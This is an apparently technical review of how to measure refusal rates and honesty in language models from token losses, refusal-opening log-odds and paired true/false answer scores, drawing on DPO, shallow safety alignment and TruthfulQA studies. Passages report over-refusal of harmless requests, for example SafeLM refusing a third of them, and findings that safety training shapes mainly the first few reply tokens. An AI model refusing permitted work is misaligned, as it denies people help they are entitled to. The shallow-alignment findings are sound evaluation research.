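Loss tracked behaviour in this result, though it is often told as a warning about likelihoods. The preferred refusals became less probable, so the loss on them rose, and the models refused less. The margin between the two replies was misleading because it improved throughout. In another run, Razin and colleagues trained on replies that came from a range of models and that people had labelled. There the preferred replies became more probable and the refusal rate did not collapse. Both results fit the idea that a lower loss on refusals goes with more refusing.

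Adding an ordinary loss term on the preferred replies prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs whose two replies were least alike in the model's internal representations raised refusal rates further. According to Razin and colleagues, Pal and colleagues (2024) had earlier shown in controlled settings that probability falls when the two replies differ by only a few edits. On UltraFeedback, a standard set of preference data, Razin and colleagues found that their measure of internal similarity predicted which pairs caused the problem, while the number of edits did not.

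They don't claim that the harm is general. Developers have used DPO successfully for years, which suggests to them that displacement is often benign.

### How high should the probability of good replies be?

Some developers have changed the training loss to limit how far the probability of preferred replies falls. Pal and colleagues proposed an extra term that keeps these replies from becoming much less probable than under the reference model, and the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron added a loss term on preferred replies. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested whether keeping the probability high is beneficial.

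They trained two chat models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO and two related methods at six settings each. Throughout training, they measured the average log-probability per token of preferred replies in a validation set, which is the loss with its sign reversed. They also had each model answer 433 prompts and used a reward model to estimate how often its answers would beat those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other chat models.

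A lower loss on the preferred replies did not reliably come with a higher win rate, and beyond some point it could come with a lower one. A curve fit the relation better than a straight line, with about 25% less error for both models. Larger margins between preferred and rejected replies didn't reliably help either, and with DPO, very large margins came with worse answers after about 1,000 steps. Shi and colleagues found that models with a lower loss were better at recalling facts, while a slightly higher loss came with more varied output and better answers to new prompts. The win rates are limited by coming from a reward model rather than people, but the researchers measured the loss on held-out replies at many points in training.

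Shi and colleagues also looked for signs that the loss had risen too far. One is a fall in the entropy over the ten most likely next tokens, measured on the preferred replies. While this entropy rises, the preferred tokens are probably still near the top of the list, but with a shrinking lead. If it then starts to fall, other tokens have become more likely than the preferred ones. This could help a researcher decide whether rising loss on alignment text is a problem, though the measure was tested against general answer quality and not against refusals or honesty.

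### Why text by other authors becomes less probable

Post-training tends to concentrate probability on the model's own phrasing. In the reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT, for example, the model wrote replies, a reward model scored them, and training made the high-scoring ones more probable. Good replies that the model never wrote received no reward. As the high-scoring replies gain probability, less is left for equally good replies in other people's words.

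The loss on a reference refusal is the sum of two parts, one for refusing and one for the wording. Suppose that before post-training a model refuses a certain request half the time, and 10% of its refusals use the reference wording. Its loss is 0.69 nats for refusing plus 2.30 for the wording, or about 3.0 nats. After post-training, the model refuses 99% of the time, but nearly always in its own stock phrase, and only one refusal in a thousand uses the reference wording. The loss for refusing falls to 0.01 nats, but the loss for the wording rises to 6.91, so the total more than doubles to 6.92 nats.

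An optional term in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning objective partly reversed the effect on general text by rewarding the model for predicting its old pretraining data. The term made the model lose less skill on standard language benchmarks, but human preference for its replies hardly changed.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied how chat models respond to text that the models themselves wrote. They measured the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, which is the model's expected loss if the next token is sampled from that distribution. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. Much of that gap must come from the difference between chat and web pages, so they also compared the model's entropy on answers to the same 20 prompts from itself and four other chat models. Its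 entropy was clearly lowest on its own answers. The difference almost vanished when they ran the base version of the model on the same answers.

All five chat models showed the effect when the researchers tested every pairing. It was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and was between 0.1 and 0.4 nats per token at about 70 billion. The researchers could trace when the effect appears in OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, because its developers released a checkpoint from each training stage. The base model showed no effect. Fine-tuning on dialogues produced it, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn of a conversation. After DPO, the effect appeared wherever the text was placed, and reinforcement learning increased it.

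Post-training also narrows the range of topics a model talks about. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama's base and chat versions eight open prompts, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 replies to each. The chat version returned to the same few topics far more often than the base version did. If a good held-out reply discussed a different food, that choice alone would raise its loss, however the reply was worded.

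This is indirect evidence about loss, because entropy depends only on the model's predictions and not on which token comes next. Higher entropy could even partly offset the extra loss. When a chat model reads someone else's reply, its predictions become less confident, and a less confident model incurs less loss on each unexpected token. The extra loss may therefore be largest where the reference first departs from what the model would have written, and smaller afterwards.

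Measurements of loss fit this pattern. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* bases the claim in its title mainly on the loss on human responses. *ThinkSafe* reported Qwen3-1.7B's perplexity on safety examples that Qwen3-1.7B wrote and on examples that another model wrote, and the two differ by 1.56 nats per token. Over 200 tokens, the difference is 311 nats, about seventy times the 4.5 nats between a 1% refusal rate and a 90% one. The two sets of examples also differ in content, so this overstates the effect of authorship alone, but even a small fraction of it would hide a large change in how often the model refuses.

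### Helpfulness, safety and the stage of training

Most of these experiments measured whether replies were helpful or generally good. Zhou and colleagues also tested safety, and LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts after training on only 13 examples of how to handle them. They tested only the finished model, so the result doesn't show whether safety rose or fell as perplexity went up. Razin and colleagues measured refusals before and after training, but in their main experiment loss and behaviour got worse together. The argument for loss and refusals moving in opposite directions therefore depends on the arithmetic of wording and the analogy with helpfulness.

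The experiments also compare different stages of one model's training, or different training objectives, whereas a researcher choosing a data mixture usually compares base models that share an objective and differ only in their training data. Neither base model has been through the training that concentrates probability on a model's own phrasing, and Asvin G. and Lindsey found almost no difference between a model's own text and text from elsewhere in the base model they tested. This reason to distrust the loss is therefore weaker for base models, although a model with a low loss can still have a persona that rarely refuses. The problem returns once the researcher post-trains the two models and scores them again on the same text.

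## Refusal dialogues: the few tokens that decide

The loss on a refusal mostly reflects its wording, because the loss is an average over every token and only a few of them, the decision tokens, determine whether the response is a refusal. Scoring the decision tokens separately removes most of the effect of wording, but researchers first have to find them.

### One refusal, token by token

Suppose a user asks, "How can I read my partner's texts without her knowing?" The reference reply is "I can't help with that. Reading her messages in secret would violate her privacy." The table gives invented losses for a model before and after a change to its training data.

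| Tokens of the reply | Loss before (nats) | Loss after (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | 2.30 | 0.51 |
| can't | 1.61 | 0.29 |
| help | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| with | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| that | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| . | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reading | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| her messages in secret would violate her privacy. (9 tokens) | 6.80 | 8.80 |
| Whole reply (16 tokens) | 14.14 | 14.03 |

The change raised the probability of opening with "I can't" from 2% to 45%. After those two words the response is a refusal, and both versions of the model predict the rest of the sentence easily. "Reading" has a high loss because an explanation can start in many ways. In this example, the new data also trained the model to explain its refusals differently, which added 3.0 nats to the loss on the explanation and cancelled nearly all of the 3.1 nats saved on the opening.

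### Where post-training changes a model

Real models show a similar concentration at the start of the reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the base and chat versions of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, on 330 harmful instructions. The chat version of Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the chat version of Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

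To find where the chat model differed from the base model, the researchers computed the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions at each position in the same harmful answers. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model predicts the rest much as the base model does.

They also began the base models' replies with the first words of a refusal and let the models continue. GPT-4 judged how many of the replies were harmful.

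| Opening supplied | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models could already continue a refusal but didn't start one often enough, like the invented mixture of a refusing and a complying persona.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had earlier studied replies to 1,000 varied requests in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. A chat model wrote each reply by greedy decoding, and they checked how highly its base version ranked each token the chat model chose. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. In three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, only 5 to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these were stylistic,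 such as "Here" and "However", but they also included "sorry" and "cannot". The two models' predictions grew closer as the reply went on. Since most of the tokens outside the top three have nothing to do with refusing, this is better evidence about post-training in general than about refusals.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) later found a decline consistent with the KL results by counting the tokens to which the base model gave more probability than the chat model did. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that the decline arises because a base model, given the opening of a refusal, already predicts the rest well. The later tokens therefore produce only small gradients, and training mostly changes the tokens that start the refusal.

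Some training methods reduce this concentration in the first few tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples and measured how strongly the model suppressed each token of 200 unsafe replies. At positions 20 to 100, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 after standard DPO. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trained models to reason about safety before answering, and their divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the response.

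In such models the decision can come well after the first token. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the conversation and then writes an explicit decision token. The divergence between its safety-trained and untrained versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then faded. For a model that reasons first, the probability of refusing is an average over the reasoning it might write:

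p(refuse | x) = E_z [ p(refuse | x, z) ]

Here z is a piece of reasoning sampled from the model. A researcher can still score the decision tokens, but has to generate the reasoning first, so the method saves much less compute. Base models and simple chat models don't require this step.

### Three scores for the same dialogue

The crudest score is the loss on the whole dialogue, including the request. For a request of S tokens and a reply of T tokens, it is

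L_dialogue = −[ Σ log p(x_s | x₁ … x_{s−1}) + Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) ] / (S + T)

Suppose the 12 tokens of the request about the partner's texts have an average loss of 3.0 nats before the change in training data and 3.1 after it. Then L_dialogue rises from 1.79 to 1.83, and the model appears slightly worse. More than 70% of the total loss comes from the user's words, which the model never has to write.

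Leaving out the request gives L, the usual loss on the response, which falls from 0.884 to 0.877. The change is now in the right direction, but it is so small that a slightly different explanation in the reference reply could have reversed it.

The third score is the log-odds of refusing against complying at the decision tokens. The researcher makes a list R of short openings that refuse and a list C of openings that comply. The probability that the model starts with one of the openings in R is

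p(R | x) = Σ_{r ∈ R} Π_j p(r_j | x, r₁ … r_{j−1})

and the score is

log-odds = log p(R | x) − log p(C | x)

In the example, R contains "I can't" and "Sorry", and C contains "You can", "Sure" and "To". The change in training data raises the probability of "I can't" from 0.02 to 0.45 and of "Sorry" from 0.01 to 0.15, so p(R | x) rises from 0.03 to 0.60, while p(C | x) falls from 0.60 to 0.20. The log-odds rise from −3.0 to 1.1. Among replies that begin in one of the listed ways, the share of refusals rises from about 5% to 75%, a change that barely shows in the loss on the response.

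### Choosing the openings

The first token may not be enough to tell a refusal from compliance, since "I" can begin "I can't" or "I can show you how". *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, in which "sorry" was the third token and "cannot", or the start of "can't" or "don't", was the seventh. It cautions that the positions of these words don't show where the outcome is determined. A practical choice is to extend each refusing or complying opening until few replies that start with it do the opposite, which a researcher can check on a sample of the model's own replies.

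*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses the same sum over several openings, but warns that the sum favours short ones. To compare languages, it therefore also takes the best-scoring opening and divides its log-probability by its length. The plain sum is more useful for estimating how often a model refuses. A longer opening has a lower probability because the model produces that exact phrase less often, and after dividing by length the result is no longer a probability. The list of openings should not include both "I can't" and "I can't help", because the sum would count the second twice.

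*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) uses a simpler version that needs only a list of refusing first tokens. It treats every other token as the alternative:

log-odds = log p(R | x) − log(1 − p(R | x))

For Gemma 2B IT, a small chat model, a single token was enough to separate harmful from harmless instructions. This version does not require a list of the many ways a helpful answer can begin. In tests reported in *SDialog* (2025), the most likely first token after harmless requests was "Here", with an average probability of only 0.26.

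Base models need more care, because "everything else" includes a lot of text that isn't an answer at all. Lin and colleagues note that base models may repeat the question or make up further questions. If a base model learns to answer instead of rambling, its probability of complying could rise while its probability of refusing stays the same. Separate lists would show this change, which the simpler score would miss. Reporting p(R | x) + p(C | x) also helps, because if the two lists together cover only 5% of the probability, the log-odds describe a small and perhaps unusual part of what the model would write.

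Developers can also train a model to start each response with a special token that marks it as a refusal or an answer, as in *Refusal Tokens* (2024). The probability of that token is easy to read, but the paper notes that the model isn't guaranteed to follow it with the matching kind of response. The paper used a judge model to measure actual refusal rates.

### How well the opening predicts refusal

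A common way to test such a score is the area under its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For every possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of refusals correctly flagged against the share of other replies wrongly flagged. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen refusal has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-refusal. It is 0.5 for an uninformative score and 1 for a perfect one.

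*Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) tested the gap between the most likely refusing first token and the most likely complying one on 100 harmful prompts in each of four models. The area under the curve was 0.84 for all 400 evaluations together and between 0.66 and 0.98 for individual models.

Because the area varies this much between models, researchers need to check the score on the models they are comparing. At 0.98 the score could nearly replace generation for ranking prompts, but at 0.66 it puts about one pair in three in the wrong order. The area also measures only how well the score separates the prompts that one model refuses from those it answers, while a researcher comparing two data mixtures wants to know which of the resulting models refuses more often.

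A score can rank prompts well without being close to the refusal rate. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) detects toxic prompts by adding up the probabilities of first tokens such as "Sorry", and notes that this sum can be quite low even when it differs greatly between toxic and harmless prompts. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) predicted the log-probability of "I can't" from the internal features of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which refused 62.7% of their harmful prompts. In one test, the best cut-off between refusing and complying was a predicted log-probability of about −28, or less than one chance in a trillion, which is far too low to be read as the chance of a refusal.

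Some replies open in a way that doesn't show whether the model will refuse, and no list of short openings will classify them correctly. A model might open with "I understand why you're worried" and refuse two sentences later, or say "I can't recommend this" and then give the instructions anyway.

### The same prompt, different answers

Even a perfect score could fall short of an area of 1, because a model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label. One request for a copyrighted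 passage produced 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 fully compliant replies.

Part of this variation comes from combining replies sampled at different temperatures, but the label still changed for 13 to 24% of prompts when Larsen compared only the five replies at a temperature of 1.0. Even under greedy decoding, it changed for 5 to 12%. He attributes those cases to small rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistent judging. The rate also depended on the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, one judge found changing labels on 32% of prompts and another on 27%.

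Most prompts got the same label every time, so the refusal probability is often close to 0 or 1. Unstable prompts were concentrated in areas where it is less clear whether the model should refuse. About 89% of the copyright requests were unstable by Larsen's measure, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) put several thousand questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ten times each. They grouped the questions by whether the model refused zero, one to five, or six to ten times. A token that typically opens a refusal was clearly more probable as the first token for questions the model mostly refused than for those it never refused. This supports using the score to estimate how often a model refuses a prompt, not just whether it refused once.

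Randomness in a model's replies can lower a score's test result even when the score is exactly right. Suppose a model refuses half the prompts with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. If the researcher labelled each prompt from a single reply, a score that gave these probabilities exactly would have an area under the ROC curve of only 0.90, because some labels would differ from the model's more likely response.

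Sampling more replies fixes this but takes more compute. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, found that estimates of how often a model fails on a prompt mostly settled after about 20 to 50 replies. If a model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time, three replies will all be refusals about 86% of the time, and the prompt will look safe. Log-odds have an advantage here because they come directly from the model's probabilities and have no sampling noise.

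Researchers should convert the log-odds of refusing to probabilities before averaging over prompts. Suppose a model has log-odds of 10 on one prompt and −2 on another. The mean is 4, which corresponds to a 98% refusal rate. But the model refuses the first prompt almost always and the second 12% of the time, so its average refusal rate is 56%. Further training could raise the first value from 10 to 20, and so the mean from 4 to 9, while barely changing how often the model refuses.

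### Refusals by base models

Base models also refuse some harmful requests, though less often than their chat versions. A test described in the discussion of *Base LLMs Refuse Too* found that Pythia 12B, a base model whose training text predates ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests. It must have learned to refuse from other kinds of writing. Newer base models may also have learned from ChatGPT replies copied into their pretraining data.

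Pythia's refusal rate also depended heavily on the prompt. The 13% rate came from a bare format that labelled the two speakers "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused every harmful request, but many of these refusals were "incompetent" ones, in which the model claims not to understand or to be unable to help. A keyword list would count such replies as refusals, but they are weak evidence of whether the model would refuse a harmful request it could fulfil.

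A base model therefore has no single refusal rate. Researchers comparing data mixtures need to use the same prompt format for every model, and preferably repeat the test with several formats, because one mixture might make a model better at recognising a particular chat layout without changing how it responds to harmful requests.

### Refusing harmless requests

If the test set contains only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything would do very well on all three scores. Suppose model A has log-odds of refusal of 3 on a harmful request and 2 on a harmless one, while model B has 2 and −4. On the harmful request, A looks better because it refuses 95% of the time, compared with 88% for B. But A also refuses the harmless request 88% of the time, compared with only 2% for B.

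A drawback of some safety training is over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tests adding value-based reflections to pretraining text. It compares the resulting models with SafeLM, whose developers filtered and rewrote harmful web text and added refusals to the pretraining data. SafeLM resisted attempts to obtain harmful answers better than the study's models did, but it refused 33.2% of harmless requests, compared with 13.6 to 17.2% for those models.

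When Minder and colleagues applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model instead, it refused only 17.3% of harmless requests, but it also became easier to get harmful answers from. Over-refusal therefore depended strongly on post-training, so a score taken on the base model could not have shown how often the finished assistant would refuse.

A test set for refusals therefore needs harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The most informative ones share words with the harmful requests. A researcher might include "How can I read my own texts on my laptop?" alongside the question about reading a partner's texts in secret. A model that refuses both has probably learned to react to the topic. The two groups also need separate results, because a model that starts refusing more requests of both kinds could keep the same average score.

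## Honest answers: knowing the truth and saying it

A low loss on honest answers is harder to interpret than a low loss on refusals, because the first few words usually identify a refusal, while an answer's honesty depends on what it asserts. The model may know the fact, may be good at predicting how careful answers are worded, or may tend to give such answers when asked.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. One is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis, but a true reference answer is "Nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles a lot."

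### What lowers the loss on a true answer

Suppose a model answers this question either in the voice of a careful source or by repeating folk wisdom, and only the careful voice ever gives the true answer. Let c be the probability of the careful voice, k the probability that this voice gets the fact right, and w the probability that a correct answer uses the exact words of the reference. The total loss on the reference is then

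−log p = −log c − log k − log w

The table shows an invented model and three changes to its training data, each of which doubles one of these numbers.

| Model | c | k | w | Total loss on the true reference (nats) | Share of replies that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.91 | 10% |
| Learns the fact | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.22 | 20% |
| Learns the reference's phrasing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.22 | 10% |
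| Answers carefully more often | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.22 | 20% |

All three changes lower the loss by 0.69 nats, but the model that learned the phrasing is no more truthful than before. The other two models look alike until they are prompted to answer carefully, which sets c to 1. The model that learned the fact is then right every time, while the one that only answers carefully more often is right half the time.

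The true answer can also become more probable but remain less probable than the myth. Suppose one in eight of the folk-wisdom replies is exactly "You may develop arthritis." The original model then writes that sentence 10% of the time and the true reference 2% of the time. Each of the three changes raises the probability of the true reference to 4%. The false one stays at 10%, except in the model that answers carefully more often, where it falls to 7.5%.

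The prompt alone can greatly change how often a model says something false. With a standard question-answering prompt, human judges rated 20.4% of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's answers as truthful. A prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised this to 58.1%, and one that encouraged falsehood lowered it to 12.5%, although the model's knowledge was the same each time. Most of the improvement came from answers like "I have no comment", which Lin and colleagues count as truthful because they assert nothing false. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%.

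A model that predicts human text more accurately isn't necessarily more truthful, because people write down their misconceptions. TruthfulQA tested GPT-3 models on questions that some people answer falsely because of such misconceptions. The smallest model, with 350 million parameters, gave true answers to 37.0% of the questions, compared with 20.4% for the largest. On similarly worded questions about ordinary trivia, larger models did better. The paper concludes that many of the errors were "imitative falsehoods", false statements that are likely in the training text. A lower loss on web text can therefore go with more false answers, which is one reason to measure loss on text chosen for its honesty instead.

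### Comparing the true answer with a false one

A simple improvement is paired scoring, which compares the probabilities of a good answer and a bad answer to the same question:

score = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

For the original model above, the score is log(0.02/0.10), or −1.61, which correctly shows that the myth is more probable. If training makes the model better at predicting a style that both answers share, both probabilities rise by the same factor and the score doesn't change.

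*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used pairs of this kind to evaluate early models at Anthropic, an AI developer. The researchers wrote about 50 comparisons for each of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, plus a group of other cases, and counted how often the model preferred the better response. The models did best on honesty, which the researchers found "a bit ironic" because the same models made things up when people talked to them.

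They also say the honesty score may have been misleading because the pairs tested a mixture of accuracy, a preference for humble wording, recognising when another source would be more useful, and unwillingness to give inaccurate information. The pairs took no account of what the model knows, which affects whether a response is honest. For example, a humble response such as "I'm not sure" is dishonest if the model can answer the question.

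TruthfulQA has a multiple-choice form that extends the comparison to several answers. The model doesn't see the options. Researchers compute the probability of each reference answer separately, then take the share that belongs to the true ones:

score = Σ_true p(a | q) / [ Σ_true p(a | q) + Σ_false p(a | q) ]

Lin and colleagues report that larger models generally did worse on both this score and the written answers. For GPT-Neo/J, a family of open models, the choice score was 12% lower at 6 billion parameters than at 125 million, and the share of written answers that were true fell from 43.6% to 26.8%.

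The two tests agree on the trend across model sizes, but this doesn't show that they agree on individual questions. Their agreement also depends on what counts as a good answer. Many of the small model's true answers were uninformative, and the share of answers that were both true and informative was 10.3% for the small model and 18.2% for the large one. By that measure, the large model was better, and the choice score ranked the two models in the wrong order.

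Paired scoring removes the effect of style only if both answers are written in the same style, and true answers to questions about myths often differ in style from false ones. The paper prints eight example questions, each with a true reference answer and a false answer from GPT-3. Five of the true answers contain a negative such as "no", "nothing" or "not", but only one of the false answers does. A model that learned to contradict the question would do well on such pairs without knowing the facts. Researchers can guard against this by writing both answers in the same form and including questions for which the surprising answer is true.

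### Answers of different lengths

Paired scores also depend on how researchers adjust for length. Total probability favours short answers, so many researchers divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. Askell and colleagues instead subtracted the log-probability that the model gives the answer without the question:

adjusted score = log p(a | q) − log p(a)

This measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. Askell and colleagues chose it because it tends to help when responses differ greatly in length, and found that it made a significant difference to their results.

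The table applies these rules to the original model in the knuckle example. The true reference has 12 tokens and the false one has 5. Without the question, their invented log-probabilities are −38 and −22.

| Scoring rule | True answer | False answer | Preferred answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total log-probability | −3.91 | −2.30 | False |
| Log-probability per token | −0.33 | −0.46 | True |
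| Total minus log-probability without the question | 34.1 | 19.7 | True |

The model writes the false sentence five times as often as the true one, but two of the three rules favour the true sentence. The average per token favours it because much of a long sentence is easy to predict once it has begun. Subtracting the sentence's log-probability without the question favours it partly because it repeats the words "crack your knuckles" from the question.

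Only the total shows how often the model would produce each sentence. But it covers just one wording of each answer, so a true answer with 20 common wordings may look less likely than a myth that people always phrase the same way. It helps to use several reference wordings for each answer and to keep them short and similar in length.

### Probability left for other answers

Like the log-odds of refusing, a paired score ignores every other reply. Suppose a model gives the true reference answer 2% of the time and the false one 10% of the time, so the score ignores the other 88% of its replies. A new data mixture then raises the true answer to 6% and the false one to 20%. The loss on the true answer falls by 1.10 nats, the paired score rises from −1.61 to −1.20, and the true answer's share of the two rises from 17% to 23%. All three measures have improved, but the model now gives the false answer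 twice as often. If the extra probability came from replies like "I don't know", the model has become less truthful.

True and false answers to the same question share much of their vocabulary, so training would plausibly make both more likely. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found this pattern on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. With more training compute, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect options typically rose together. But for any given probability on the correct option, the probability on the incorrect ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

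They give the example of a question with four options, where the model assigns the correct one a probability of 0.4. If the other three have 0.2 each, the model is marked right. If one wrong option has the remaining 0.6, the model is marked wrong. The loss on the correct option is 0.92 nats in both cases.

This also helps explain why loss changes smoothly. For about 90% of the questions on one science test, the log-probability of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. When Schaeffer and colleagues divided the probability of the correct option by the total probability of all the listed options, only 40% of questions passed that threshold, and scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The loss on a true answer is easier to predict because it leaves out the competing answers, but those answers determine whether the model says something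 false. Researchers who use paired scores should therefore report the probability of each answer as well as the ratio.

### Do scored answers match written ones?

The most direct test is to let a model write its answer and check whether it matches the answer obtained by scoring. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, ran this test on six chat models released in 2023. They used MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and 414 survey questions about public issues. The scored answer was the option letter with the highest probability as the first token of the reply. For the written answer, the model replied freely and a trained classifier identified the option it chose.

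On the survey questions, the answer scored from the first token differed from the written answer 66.2% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the smallest, and 13.3% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter one. Part of the mismatch came from refusals, because a model could give the highest probability to one letter as its first token and then decline to give an opinion. The scored answer was also easy to influence. When the prompt contained a sample question answered with "C", the largest Llama 2 model's scored answer was "C" about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

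The results for MMLU show that similar totals can hide different answers.

| Model | Scored and written answers differ | Accuracy, written | Accuracy, scored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

For Mistral 7B, the two accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, but the answers differ on about one question in seven. That much disagreement might be acceptable if the goal is only to rank models by accuracy, but not for studying which questions a model answers honestly.

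*Look at the Text* (2024) also found that changes to the prompt affected written answers less than they affected first-token scores. It reports similar robustness only when the written and first-token answers matched, as they did for one of its models, Mistral.

Both papers test a crude kind of scoring, since a chat model may start with "Sure" instead of a letter. Wang and colleagues didn't test the probabilities of whole answers, which TruthfulQA uses, and called for others to compare those with written answers too. Their results are a reason to check paired scores against written answers, but they don't show how often the two would disagree. The mismatch was also smaller in larger Llama 2 models, so these rates may not apply to current models.

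Scoring gave more stable results than generation in a later comparison. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, tested whether telling Llama 3.1 8B that it was a particular kind of person, such as a woman or a migrant, changed its accuracy on MMLU. They ran the test once with generated answers and once with scoring, which picked the option letter that gave the text the highest probability. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 0.013 with scoring and 0.020 with generation. They interpret the extra variation as noise caused by small changes in the prompt.

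A steadier measure makes it easier to see a real difference between two models. But Sorokovikova and colleagues measured how much each score varied, not how well the scored answers matched the answers the model wrote. A score can also be steady because it isn't affected by something that changes what the model writes. For a user, variation caused by the prompt is part of the model's behaviour.

### Judging an answer and giving it

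Researchers can also ask a model directly whether an answer is true. This should separate the model's knowledge from its answers, since a model that has learned the facts about knuckles should reject the myth even if it would have repeated it in its own answer. The generator-validator gap is the mismatch between what a model produces and what it accepts as correct.

*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the small model Gemma-2-2B completed the sentence "Olives are a kind of", its most likely next word was "fruit", but when asked whether olives are fruit, it said no. The researchers measured this gap by correlating, across many possible answers, the log-odds of producing each answer with the log-odds of saying "yes" to it. For questions about categories like this, the correlation was 0.76 over all answers and 0.55 over the correct ones alone. So among correct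 answers, the probability of producing one was only a moderate guide to how confidently the model would endorse it.

Some of this gap is reasonable. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, point out that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both be correct answers to a question, but a model should usually produce the more common one. The probability of an answer therefore reflects how common its wording is as well as whether the model considers it correct. To separate the two, they imagine an agent that never gives an answer it believes is false, unless someone asks for a wrong answer, in which case it never gives one it believes is true. From this they derive

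log-odds that y is correct = log p(y | asked for a correct answer) − log p(y | asked for an incorrect answer) + log r

The last term is zero if the agent's preference for common wordings is equally strong in both cases, and the researchers leave it out in practice. They also test a version that needs less compute and subtracts log p(y), the same adjustment Askell and colleagues used to correct for length.

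This correction can make the score a worse predictor of behaviour. Suppose the original model in the knuckle example gives the myth 30% of the time when asked for a wrong answer, and gives the true reference 0.1% of the time. The corrected score is log(0.10/0.30), or −1.10, for the myth and log(0.02/0.001), or 3.00, for the truth. This suggests that the model knows the answer, but when a user just asks the question, it still writes the false sentence five times as often as the true one. The correction helps show what a model knows, but predicting what it will say requires the uncorrected probabilities. The correction may also work poorly on base models, because the model has to understand a request for a wrong answer.

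In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) traced how knowing and saying develop during training. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on sentences stating them. At each epoch, they asked the models to supply the fact and to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. The models consistently learned to judge answers before they could supply them. For a time, they judged answers well above chance but could supply almost none of the facts. The training loss fell steadily and did not reveal this gap.

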